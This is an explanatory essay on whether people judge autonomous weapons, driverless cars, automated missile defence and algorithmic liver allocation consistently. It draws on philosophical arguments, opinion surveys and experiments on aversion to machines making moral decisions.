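# Machines that decide who lives and dies: are our judgments about weapons, cars, missile defence and medicine consistent?

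## What is being compared, and what would count as inconsistency?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Some objections to autonomous weapons concern accidents. Another objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however well it works.

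Other machines also make life-and-death decisions. A driverless car may have to choose whom to endanger in the last second before a crash. A ship's gun can fire on an incoming missile without human approval, and a formula ranks patients waiting for a new liver. Someone who condemns the weapon and accepts the rest may have a good reason for treating them differently, or may hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

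### Four cases

The first case is a drone that selects and attacks a soldier no human chose. The closest recorded example comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government pursued retreating fighters with several weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a UN expert panel's account that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It also reprints doubts about whether any did so. The panel did not state outright that any drone killed a person on its own, and Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the Kargu-2 can work autonomously but that we don't know whether it did. The drone's manufacturer does advertise people as possible targets.

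Investigators have firmer evidence about a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports the findings of a New York Times investigation. Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station, with no radio link back. The software on one drone chose its own target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three civilians. The software was therefore targeting an object, not a person. With most AI-guided drones in that war, an operator designates the target and software takes over for the final seconds, which does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries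 that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside. One such incentive is that a drone operating without a radio link gives the enemy no link to jam.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, too close for a driverless car to stop. If the car brakes in its lane, it will probably hit her; if it swerves, it may hit a cyclist. Whatever the software does, it makes a crash trade-off, a choice between courses of action that put different people at risk. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a philosophical comparison of weapons with cars, Dombrovszki (2021) counts such choices as decisions about life and death, though a car faces them only sometimes.

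The ship's gun is a close-in weapon such as the Phalanx, a last defence against missiles. It is a form of automated missile defence, which can detect, classify and shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a human approving each shot. A crew member supervises the gun and can stop it. The ICRC counts these guns as autonomous weapons because they fire when sensor readings fit a general "target profile". Dombrovszki reserves the term for systems with no human supervisor, which excludes the Phalanx. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons but approves of the Phalanx may therefore be using the narrower definition rather than being inconsistent. The missile has nobody aboard, so a shot that works as planned need not kill anyone.

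According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the UK's national scheme has offered livers from donors who suffered brain death to named patients since 20 March 2018. Super-urgent patients, who will not live long without a transplant, come first. For the ordinary waiting list, the scheme uses the Transplant Benefit Score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that this score combines 21 facts about the recipient with seven about the donor to predict how much survival each patient would gain from the transplant. Patients with lower scores keep waiting, and some die while they wait. An allocation system is software or a scoring rule, like this one, that ranks patients for a scarce treatment or decides whether to provide care.

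### In-principle, contingent and pro tanto

A contingent objection depends on facts that could change, such as error rates. Dombrovszki classes the complaint that a drone cannot tell a fighter from a farmer as contingent. The strength of such complaints varies with the setting. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested that a robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the laws of war, while one that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Better sensors or a simpler battlefield would weaken the objection.

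An in-principle objection would stand even if the machine made no more mistakes than a human. Heyns raised one in the same report, in a passage Rešlová also reprints. He wrote that even if robots could obey the laws of war and could be proven to save lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when. He added that the question applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians.

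Someone who says "A machine cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage" may mean that present software can't do it, or that weighing deaths takes a kind of judgement no software could have. One way to find out is to ask whether they would withdraw the objection if the machine did better than soldiers do.

Two critics can both object in principle to delegating killing to machines and still disagree about how much that objection weighs. Heyns treated the question of whether delegation is inherently wrong as overriding. On his view, if it is, no number of lives saved could justify it. A milder critic could agree that delegating a killing is always bad in itself, yet treat this as a pro tanto reason, which always counts but can be outweighed. That critic could permit delegation where enough lives depend on it.

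### The consistency test

The consistency test checks whether the feature said to make one case wrong is also present in a case judged acceptable. In steps:

1. A critic names the feature that makes the drone's attack wrong.
2. Somebody finds that feature in another case, for instance the liver score.
3. The critic judges the liver score acceptable.

The critic believes that anything with the feature is wrong, which is what it means to say that the feature *makes* something wrong. She also grants that the liver score has the feature, but she denies that the score is wrong. These three beliefs are inconsistent, so she has to give up at least one.

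She can give up the claim that F makes a decision wrong, and with it her objection. She can reject the liver score as well as the drone. Or she can find a relevant feature G that the drone has and the score lacks, and say that F makes a decision wrong only in combination with G. Dombrovszki, who charges critics of autonomous weapons with a double standard, gives them the same options, arguing that they must welcome both technologies or rule out both unless they can find a morally relevant distinction.

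The test gives no reason to drop the objection rather than reject the second case. The comparison with cars, often presented as a defence of weapons, could as easily turn someone against cars. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whose argument against autonomous weapons Dombrovszki examines, tried to find a difference between weapons and cars, but added that it would not ultimately trouble them if their argument ruled out driverless cars as well.

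It is easy to find a difference between two cases but harder to find a relevant one, because G has to matter for some reason other than removing the contradiction. Drones fly and liver scores do not, for example, but nobody thinks this bears on the morality of either. The amended principle also applies to the remaining cases, where it may condemn something the critic wanted to keep or excuse something she wanted to condemn.

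The contradiction is this sharp only when the objection is absolute. If F gives only a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, the critic can say without contradiction that the liver score has F, that F counts against it, and that the score is still acceptable because of the lives it saves. But she then has to explain how she weighs these considerations. If saving lives outweighs the objection in the hospital, she has to explain why it could not do so on a battlefield where the drone would also save lives.

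Contingent objections usually pass the test easily, because the facts differ from case to case. Someone may distrust a drone that has to recognise people in a city and trust a gun that fires at fast-moving missiles over open water. She is applying the same standard, a tolerable rate of error, to two machines that meet it to different degrees.

### The liver score as a worked example

Heyns concluded that machines should not have powers of life and death over humans because they "lack morality and mortality" or, put simply, cannot understand what a death means. His wording does not limit this conclusion to weapons.

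The liver score has no understanding of what it does. It turns 28 inputs into a prediction that helps to settle which of two patients is offered the liver, and the other may die without one. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and students, starts from the premise that organ allocation "often implies life and death decisions". If that is right, a machine without understanding is helping to make such decisions, and anyone who objects to that in principle but approves of the score has to give up one of the two views.

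The critic may drop the objection and conclude that it doesn't matter whether the drone grasps a death. The drone's attack might still be wrong because the drone makes mistakes, or because no human can fairly be blamed for them, but she would have to argue for those claims separately.

She may reject the score and want people who understand death to do the ranking, but this could mean more deaths. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation of several ways of allocating livers, in which ranking by benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list than the older practice of allocation by transplant units. A simulation is weaker evidence than a count of actual patients, but an absolute in-principle objection would require her to reject the score even if the simulation was accurate. If she would not accept the extra deaths in that case, her objection is at most pro tanto,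 meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

One response is to find a relevant difference. For example, people who understand death designed the score, so their understanding informs each ranking. This is true and seems relevant, but it is also true of a drone that follows a fixed target profile, since a person who understands death can write the profile for "soldier". If human authorship excuses the score, it largely excuses that drone too.

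Another possible difference is supervision, since a transplant team can review the offer before anyone operates. This would also justify using a drone if an officer had enough time and information to use a veto. It would no longer justify using the transplant score if doctors approved its rankings without checking them.

Most people will answer that the score kills nobody, because the disease causes the death and no one intends it. This answer draws on the doctrine of double effect, on which intending a death is harder to justify than causing one as a foreseen side effect. It does separate the drone from the score, but it also narrows the objection to the claim that a machine's failure to grasp death matters only where somebody intends to kill. The critic then has to explain why understanding matters only in those cases. Her narrower objection also no longer applies to the driverless car,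 which nobody sends out to kill, whether or not she meant to approve of it.

### What a machine does when it "decides"

Hindustan Times reports that Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, said after the July strike that "machines are making decisions to strike". The ICRC rejects this way of describing weapons that pick their own targets, and holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and to carry out the attack.

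Sometimes a machine "decides" by applying a rule that humans fixed beforehand. The MELD score, which Germany adopted for allocating livers in 2006, uses only three blood values, so anyone with the formula can recompute a patient's place. A landmine follows an even simpler rule. At other times a machine reaches a result that nobody foresaw. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after an attack has begun and so use force in circumstances their users never expected. It wants a treaty to ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

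"Nobody foresaw it" can also mean different things. The soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, and the designers of a liver score do not know who will top the list next week, though both know the rule. With a learned system, even the builders may be unable to say which inputs will produce which output. The Zaporizhzhia drone falls somewhere between, because humans chose the kind of object it should attack and trained software classified which objects were of that kind.

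An argument can go wrong by switching between two senses of "decide". Suppose a critic objects to drones because they reach results nobody foresaw, and someone replies that the liver score also "decides". The charge of inconsistency fails because the score applies a published rule and so lacks the feature she objected to. A manufacturer makes the reverse mistake if it describes a learned targeting system as merely following instructions.

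### Whose inconsistency?

Inconsistency may appear in one person's opinions, a critic's argument or a country's laws, and finding it in one of these is poor evidence that it exists in the others.

Majorities on separate questions show much less about consistency than answers from the same people to both questions. If 70 per cent of a hypothetical population rejected autonomous weapons and 60 per cent accepted driverless cars, at least 30 per cent would have to hold both views, because the figures add up to 130. If both figures were 50 per cent, it could be that nobody held both. A person who holds both views contradicts herself only if her reason for rejecting weapons also applies to cars, and we cannot tell whether it does from a survey without questions about reasons.

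An argument fails the test if its premises, taken literally, condemn something that its author and audience accept, whatever the author thinks about cars. Dombrovszki mainly targets arguments of this kind, and he says he aims to expose bias in the debate, not to make the case for autonomous weapons. Part of his evidence is that scholars of driverless cars try to solve the problem of who is responsible for a death, while scholars of war more often treat it as a reason for a ban. That difference could arise without any one scholar being inconsistent, if different people write the two literatures.

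Laws are based on more than moral principle. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others, so ships' guns could still be allowed. Its position paper sets ethical concerns aside and argues from the laws of war. A soldier may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its strike, which changes his legal protection, whereas a missile remains a lawful target throughout. States have not yet agreed to such a rule. A News reports that the review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, meeting in Geneva in November 2026, gave its expert group two more years and left open whether the result will be binding.

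The need for enforcement is another reason for the law to differ from morality. A drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator designates the target. According to Hindustan Times, investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done only because they recovered an unencrypted computer from the wreckage. A government might therefore, without contradicting itself, ban more drones than it thinks wrong because inspectors could check the wider ban.

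## Do people who reject autonomous weapons accept the other machines?

Some do. In 2020, between 19 and 50 per cent of American adults supported driverless cars without supporting autonomous weapons. The range is wide because the researchers published only the totals for each machine, not how people who rejected weapons answered the question about cars. The 2026 polls omit this breakdown too.

### Cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence

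The 2020 figures come from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American adults. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues asked 1,000 people in the survey's 2018 round and a different 1,000 in its 2020 round about four machines. Each question asked people to imagine that a technology had advanced enough to work with little or no human input, then asked whether they supported or opposed this, with no neutral option. The weapons could target and fire with no human input after activation, which is close to the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. The other machines were self-driving cars and trucks, autonomous surgical systems, and software that responds automatically to cyber attacks.

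Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, gave the percentages who were somewhat or very supportive:

| Machine | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Driverless cars | 47.7 | 49.9 |
| Surgery | 45.3 | 38.1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 40.7 | 31.0 |

Weapons had the least support in both 2018 and 2020, but their gap with cars grew from only seven points to 19, mainly because support for weapons fell. Support for autonomous surgery also fell and ended up closer to weapons than to cars, so the public was not dividing machines neatly into weapons and everything else.

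Respondents could also support driverless cars without accepting a crash trade-off, or even thinking about whom the car should hit, because the question described a vehicle that needs no driver. The surgery question similarly leaves out scarcity. Horowitz and colleagues asked whether AI should allocate limited healthcare resources, the nearest match to the liver score, but did not report the answers.

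They also asked how likely people would be to support autonomous weapons in a mission of high importance to national security. In 2020 the average was 2.31 out of 4, against 2.03 for the general question about weapons, but still on the opposing side of the 2.5 midpoint. The shift was bigger in a 2018 Brookings survey, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, where 30 per cent supported developing AI for warfare and 45 per cent did if adversaries were developing it. So some people's objection seems to be one that can be outweighed, or that depends on what other countries do. I would be careful with the 2020 comparison, though, because the wording changed from supporting a development to being likely to support a mission, and averages don't show whose answers changed.

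Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, found no clear gap between people's ratings of weapons and cars. In October 2022 they showed 1,008 Americans scenarios about AI in cars, armed drones, general surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation. The scenarios also varied in how much control a human kept, how accurate the system was and who regulated it. Each person rated at least four scenarios from 1 to 5 for support and for trust. This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers choose each scenario's features at random so they can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the ratings.

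Support for armed drones was 0.05 points higher than for cars, and support for surgery was 0.08 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only police surveillance differed clearly from cars, scoring 0.16 points higher. Full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points compared with manual control, while the ability to switch between human and machine control did not lower it. Raising accuracy from 85 to 99 per cent increased support by 0.39 points, though this is an average over all five domains, not a figure for weapons alone.

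These results do not show that Americans see autonomous armed drones and driverless cars alike. In roughly two thirds of the drone scenarios a human kept some or all of the control, so most of the armed drones were not autonomous weapons. Testing whether people judge the two alike would require comparing fully autonomous drones with fully autonomous cars, but Kreps and colleagues estimated the effects of domain and autonomy separately.

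Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 local officials in the United States in October 2020. On a five-point scale, support averaged 3.14 for driverless cars and 2.96 for autonomous surgery. (Horowitz and Kahn describe 1 as strong support and 5 as strong opposition, which would reverse the ranking, but they interpret higher scores as more support throughout.) The officials also rated nine other uses of AI. The table gives net support, meaning the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, for some of them:

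| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 |
| Monitoring the population for illegal behaviour | −27 |
| Prison sentences | −32 |

Decisions about the transplant list also drew more opposition than support. The officials objected more to AI in sentencing, where lives are rarely at stake, than to AI in the use of force, so their dislike of machine decisions extended beyond killing. However, the items were only a few words long and did not specify whether a human would approve the AI's proposals.

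### Opinion in 2026

All of these surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In late June 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 American adult citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Fifty-seven per cent said they definitely would not let it drive them and their family on the highway, and the same share definitely would not let it choose military targets and fire weapons. More people, 65 per cent, ruled out letting it fly a passenger plane they were on, and 58 per cent of parents ruled out letting it decide their child's medical treatment.

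The equal totals may not mean that weapons have stopped being the least accepted machines, because YouGov asked whether people would ride in the car, not whether they would allow such cars on the road. Horowitz and colleagues found a gap between those two attitudes: in 2020 the average was 2.41 for supporting driverless cars and 2.19 for being willing to ride in one. A question about one's own family probably lowers the answer further. Few Americans expect an autonomous weapon to attack them, so the equal totals may combine fear of a crash with a moral objection to the weapon.

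Polls that ask only about weapons find larger majorities. In a 2026 poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, 79 per cent of Americans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75 per cent said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54 per cent agreed with both statements. "Always" sounds like an objection in principle, while "not yet" sounds like one that better technology could remove, so the poll doesn't show whether people who agreed with both would still object if the machines were reliable. In the same poll, 49 per cent supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them.

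Campaigners have also paid for polls. Horowitz and colleagues cite one, published in 2019, that Ipsos ran for Human Rights Watch, which wants lethal autonomous weapons banned. In that poll, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed these weapons.

The closest figures on scarce care come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project led by Rutgers University researchers. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on who gets priority for a medical procedure. The same was true of hiring, loans, college admission and parole. Between 45 and 54 per cent said AI should not be used at all in those decisions. As far as such different questions can be compared, opposition to a machine that ranks patients is therefore at least as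 broad as opposition to one that kills. Respondents were probably not thinking of a points formula like the liver score, which doctors already use and few people would call AI.

Americans' opinions of AI's driving and medical advice are improving. The 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey found that the share who think AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice by five. Most of the shift was towards rating AI about the same as people, not better. Americans still hesitate to rely on it for either task. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that they are less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses or driving their taxis than with AI proofreading or searching online.

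### How many people hold both views

In the 2018 totals, rounded to the nearest ten, 60 per cent did not support autonomous weapons and 50 per cent supported driverless cars. At least 10 per cent must therefore have held both views, and as many as 50 per cent could have, if no one who supported the cars supported the weapons. If *r* per cent reject weapons and *a* per cent accept another machine, the share who do both is at least *r* + *a* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *r* and *a*.

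In 2020, 69 per cent of adults did not support autonomous weapons and 49.9 per cent supported driverless cars, so between 18.9 and 49.9 per cent held both views. That is 27 to 72 per cent of those who did not support the weapons, so these totals don't show whether most of them accepted driverless cars. The equivalent range is 10 to 55 per cent for autonomous surgery and 24 to 69 per cent for cyber defence. Sampling error of about three points on each total makes these limits slightly less certain.

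If opinions about weapons and cars were unrelated, about 34 per cent of adults would have rejected the weapons and accepted the cars. People who like one AI system probably tend to like others, which would make the true figure lower, but nobody has published the correlation between these two opinions.

We can learn even less about individuals from YouGov's 2026 totals. Since 57 per cent definitely refused each machine, the share of the country that definitely refused the weapon but did not definitely refuse the car could be anywhere from zero to 43 per cent.

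Even a complete cross-tabulation would not show people's reasons. Horowitz and Kahn asked officials to explain their views of cars and surgery in their own words. The most common themes for cars were safety, effects on society and technical reliability. For surgery, they were reliability, safety and "human values". People therefore do not appeal to human values only when judging weapons. Horowitz and Kahn did not analyse reasons for opposing military AI, so their work cannot show whether the same officials appealed to human values in that case.

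### Links within the same people

Horowitz and Kahn compared individual officials' support for driverless cars with their willingness to ride in one. The two matched for 51 per cent of officials, while 39 per cent were more supportive than willing to ride and 10 per cent were more willing to ride than supportive. So even within a single domain, 49 per cent gave answers that differed.

The best individual-level evidence on weapons comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated that system the least appropriate,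 but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

Jungherr and colleagues also measured something close to the in-principle objection. They asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Agreement barely predicted opinions of the six uses taken together. People who agreed more tended to be slightly more supportive of the three non-lethal uses and less supportive of the three lethal ones. The link was clearest for the fully autonomous lethal system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17 (standardising puts predictors on a common scale so that their strengths can be compared).

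So people who object in principle to lethal autonomy generally did not reject the other military machines. But the coefficient of −0.17 is modest, which suggests that a fair number of people endorsed the principle and still found the autonomous system acceptable. Jungherr and colleagues note that they described a defensive system, and they expect an attacking weapon would have produced a stronger link. Their analysis does not include cars or medicine.

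In the 2020 survey, Republicans were less supportive of driverless cars than Democrats and more supportive of autonomous weapons, after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for age, education and other traits. Among the local officials, Democrats were more favourable to AI in transplant decisions and Republicans to AI in the use of force. A general liking or dislike of machines would not produce these party differences. Worry about bias in algorithms, by contrast, predicted officials' attitudes to all nine uses of AI, so some of the opposition to AI in transplant decisions and in the use of force comes from the same people.

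### Familiarity, trust and perceived benefit

For the 2020 survey, Horowitz and colleagues built a familiarity index from 0 to 5. People scored points for using AI at home, at work and to choose music or films, and for answering two quiz questions about AI correctly. People with high familiarity showed 9 per cent more support for driverless cars than people with low familiarity, 10 per cent more for autonomous surgery and 6 per cent more for cyber defence. Their support for autonomous weapons was no different. On the quiz questions alone, people who got more right supported these weapons less.

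Horowitz and colleagues think the reason is that ordinary people may encounter driverless cars or surgical robots but have no experience of autonomous weapons. Each extra point on the familiarity index went with about 0.09 more support for cars on the four-point scale, and the average respondent scored 1.26. Familiarity would therefore account for roughly 0.12 of the 0.38-point gap between the average ratings of cars and weapons, a little under a third. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that using AI makes people like driverless cars, when a liking for new technology may explain both.

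The data on ride-hailing apps such as Uber support that suspicion. Among people who had never used one, 42 per cent supported driverless cars, against more than 60 per cent of users. Horowitz and colleagues explain this by arguing that someone who already lets a stranger drive has less trouble letting a machine do it. But in their regression tables, frequent use of these apps also predicts support for autonomous weapons, by 0.15 points per step of frequency compared with 0.19 for cars. Being used to a stranger driving is unlikely to explain support for weapons, so frequent use more likely reflects a general openness to new technology.

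Familiarity with AI has grown fast since then. Rutgers reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 20 per cent had used AI for medical advice. In YouGov's June poll, 52 per cent of people who use AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8 per cent of those who never use it. If the 2020 pattern holds, wider use should raise support for the civilian machines but have little effect on support for weapons. None of these organisations has reported a comparison that would test this.

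Low trust does not set weapons apart either. Kreps and colleagues found that people supported AI more than they trusted it in all five domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.054 for armed drones and 0.050 for cars. Local officials worried more about the safety of driverless cars than of autonomous surgery but still supported the cars more. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), only 23 per cent of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Such general distrust would count against a car or a liver score as much as against a drone.

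Worry about civilian casualties fits the ranking better. In both surveys by Horowitz and colleagues, people were most concerned about the danger that autonomous weapons pose to civilians. The average rating for this concern in 2020 was 1.6 on a scale where 1 meant "extremely concerned", compared with 2.0 for the safety of surgery and of cyber defence. Part of the opposition to autonomous weapons therefore depends on the risk of accidents.

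Perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of support for military AI in the nine-country survey. People who expected AI to help the economy, government planning and humanity's response to major threats were much more favourable to military AI, including the fully autonomous system, for which the standardised coefficient was 0.74. This explains why some people support such a weapon and others don't, but not why the same person might rate a weapon below a car, because her view of AI in general is the same whichever machine she is rating. To explain that, researchers would have to ask how much benefit people expect from each machine. Kreps and colleagues came closest, with a follow-up experiment in which people's doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks helped to explain their low support for replacing human content moderators with AI. They did not run that analysis for drones or cars.

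Attitudes to military force are relevant to judgments about weapons but not cars, while views of AI in general are relevant to both. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who were more accepting of force were also more accepting of military AI, whatever they thought of AI's benefits. Some opponents of autonomous weapons may therefore object more to the weapon than to its autonomy. This probably does not explain all of the opposition, because support fell more sharply between supervised and unsupervised AI when the use was lethal than when it was not. However, the six uses also differed in ways other than lethality, since recommending an evacuation route is a very different task from destroying an enemy unit. Separating the effect of killing from the effect of autonomy requires experiments that change one feature of a story at a time.

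## What do people object to when a machine decides who lives?

Researchers can test whether people object to a decision itself or to a machine making it by giving two groups the same story and changing only who decides. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) did this in nine studies of driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. The participants were Americans and Canadians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine decider. Participants then rated whether it was appropriate for that decider to make such decisions, whether it should make them, and whether someone should forbid it from making them. Bigman and Gray averaged the answers into a permissibility rating from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most accepting.

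### The four decisions

Participants in the driving study read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. The study did not describe a crash. In the parole study, either a state committee of experts and community representatives or a supercomputer called CompNet made the decision.

The military studies again used CompNet. A US drone over Baghdad finds a man hiding in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist, and either CompNet or a Colonel Jones decides to fire a missile despite the danger to civilians. In the medical story, a child named Jason has a spinal injury and will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a system called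 HealthComp decides whether to operate.

The table shows the average ratings. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. The values marked "about" are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Story | People recruited | What participants learned about results | Human | Machine | *d* |
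|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 242 | Nothing | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 241 | Nothing | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike | 242 | Misses the terrorist, kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Drone strike, no mention of compassion | 243 | Same | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike | 485 | Failure for half of them, success for the rest | 3.53 | 1.90 | about 1.5 |
| Surgery | 240 | Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
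| Surgery | 239 | Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Surgery | 482 | Decider succeeds 75 or 95 per cent of the time | 2.94 | 2.49 | about 0.4 |

Participants rated the machine below the human every time, and no machine's average in the table reached the midpoint of 3. The aversion in these studies was general, and participants reacted in much the same way to a computer deciding parole. This is a problem for philosophers who treat public revulsion at killer robots as evidence that weapons are special.

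These findings make participants look more consistent than critics of autonomous weapons are often said to be. Someone who dislikes both CompNet's missile strike and its parole decisions is applying one standard to both. But different people read the different stories, so the studies cannot show that any one person applied the same standard across them. Bigman and Gray also define aversion only as finding the machine less acceptable than a human, so a participant could find a driverless car somewhat less acceptable than a human driver and still want it on the road.

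### Comparing the gaps

Weapons do not stand out by effect size. The gap was widest for driving and parole, narrowest for surgery, and mostly in between for drone strikes. Taken at face value, this would mean that people object more to a machine driving a car than to one firing missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion surveys.

The stories are too different for us to compare their gaps. Each gap depends on the human's rating as well as the machine's, and human drivers scored 4.33 because nearly everyone accepts that people drive. Colonel Jones scored 2.97 after killing four children. Among the machines, the car program scored highest, at 2.80, and the drone computer scored lowest, at 1.65 to 1.90, with the parole computer in the same range. This order agrees better with the surveys. The drone computer also scored so close to the bottom of the scale that its gap had little room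 to grow.

The studies also described the machine and the human differently. In the first drone and surgery studies, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" while the human had plenty of it. The driving and parole stories didn't make this contrast. When Bigman and Gray removed the contrast from the drone story, *d* fell from 1.26 to 1.03. In a third version, which restored it and told half the participants that the strike succeeded, *d* rose to about 1.5. Since *d* can vary by about half a point for nearly the same drone story, we can conclude very little from a difference of 0.3 between drones and cars.

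The studies do establish that the gap exists in all four domains. To rank the domains, researchers would have to change the setting while keeping the outcome, the description of the decider and the human alternative as similar as possible. The registered plan for *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment scheduled for May 2026 with about 1,500 American adults, comes closer to this. It compares autonomous weapons with AI judges and also varies how humans govern the system. The registration gives no results.

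### Machines that cannot think or feel

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machine deciders because machines lack a full mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. In the parole study, participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience. They rated the committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience.

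A mediation analysis estimated how much of the permissibility gap between human and machine remains after adjusting for these ratings. The gap shrank by about three fifths for parole and by about five sixths in the first drone study, where the remainder could have been due to chance. So people who saw less mind in the decider also tended to find its decisions less permissible, and this statistically accounts for most of the gap.

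That does not prove that the perceived lack of mind causes the objection, since disapproval could also lower people's ratings of a mind. There is a sign of this in the third drone study, where participants credited the decider with more mind when the strike succeeded than when it failed (2.89 against 2.56). Success might show that a decider plans well, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the decider can feel pain, happiness and fear, which half of the questions were about.

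Two further experiments varied the decision-maker's mental capacities directly. In one, 485 people read about a Colonel Jones whose capacities for thought and feeling were each described as high or low. A colonel with a low capacity for feeling scored 2.76 for permissibility, and one with a high capacity scored 3.24. For thought, the scores were 2.71 and 3.27. So people want a human who orders a missile strike to be able to think and feel. Even the less capable colonels scored well above every rating CompNet received, though those ratings came from a separate study.

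The other experiment tried to make the machine seem to have feelings. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive voice raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility hardly changed (2.29 against 2.43, a difference that could be chance). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to feel unnerves people, which may have cancelled out the benefit. A simpler explanation is that few participants believed the machine had feelings, since 1.95 out of 5 is still very low.

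If participants object because the machine has no mind, their objection resembles Heyns's complaint that machines "lack morality and mortality", and it applies equally to the car and the liver score, which have no feelings either. People who reject the drone on this ground but accept the others still need a relevant difference between them. The drone studies may point to one. In all three, the machine's inability to feel explained more of the gap than its inability to think, whereas for parole it was the other way round. Perhaps people think that feeling matters more when the decision is to kill. But nearly everyone gave the drone computer the lowest possible score for feeling, so it is hard to tell statistically whether people object to its inability to feel or to its being a machine.

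### Better results and human control

If the aversion came from fear of mistakes, good results should reduce it. They reduced it only slightly. When the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians, people rated both Colonel Jones and CompNet higher than when it killed the children, but the gap between the two did not reliably change. When Jason recovered from his operation, people still preferred that the doctor had made the decision.

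One good outcome can be luck, so these results don't show that people object to machines in principle. Bigman and Gray came closer to showing this with the 482 people in the last row of the table. They all read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time. Each then read about one decider, Dr Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. The higher rate made no reliable difference to their ratings. They rated a doctor with an average record (2.94) slightly above a machine with an excellent one (2.63), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

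Participants may have paid little attention to success rates, whoever was deciding, since the better record did not reliably help the doctor either. So although this looks like a preference for humans that no track record would change, it may not be one.

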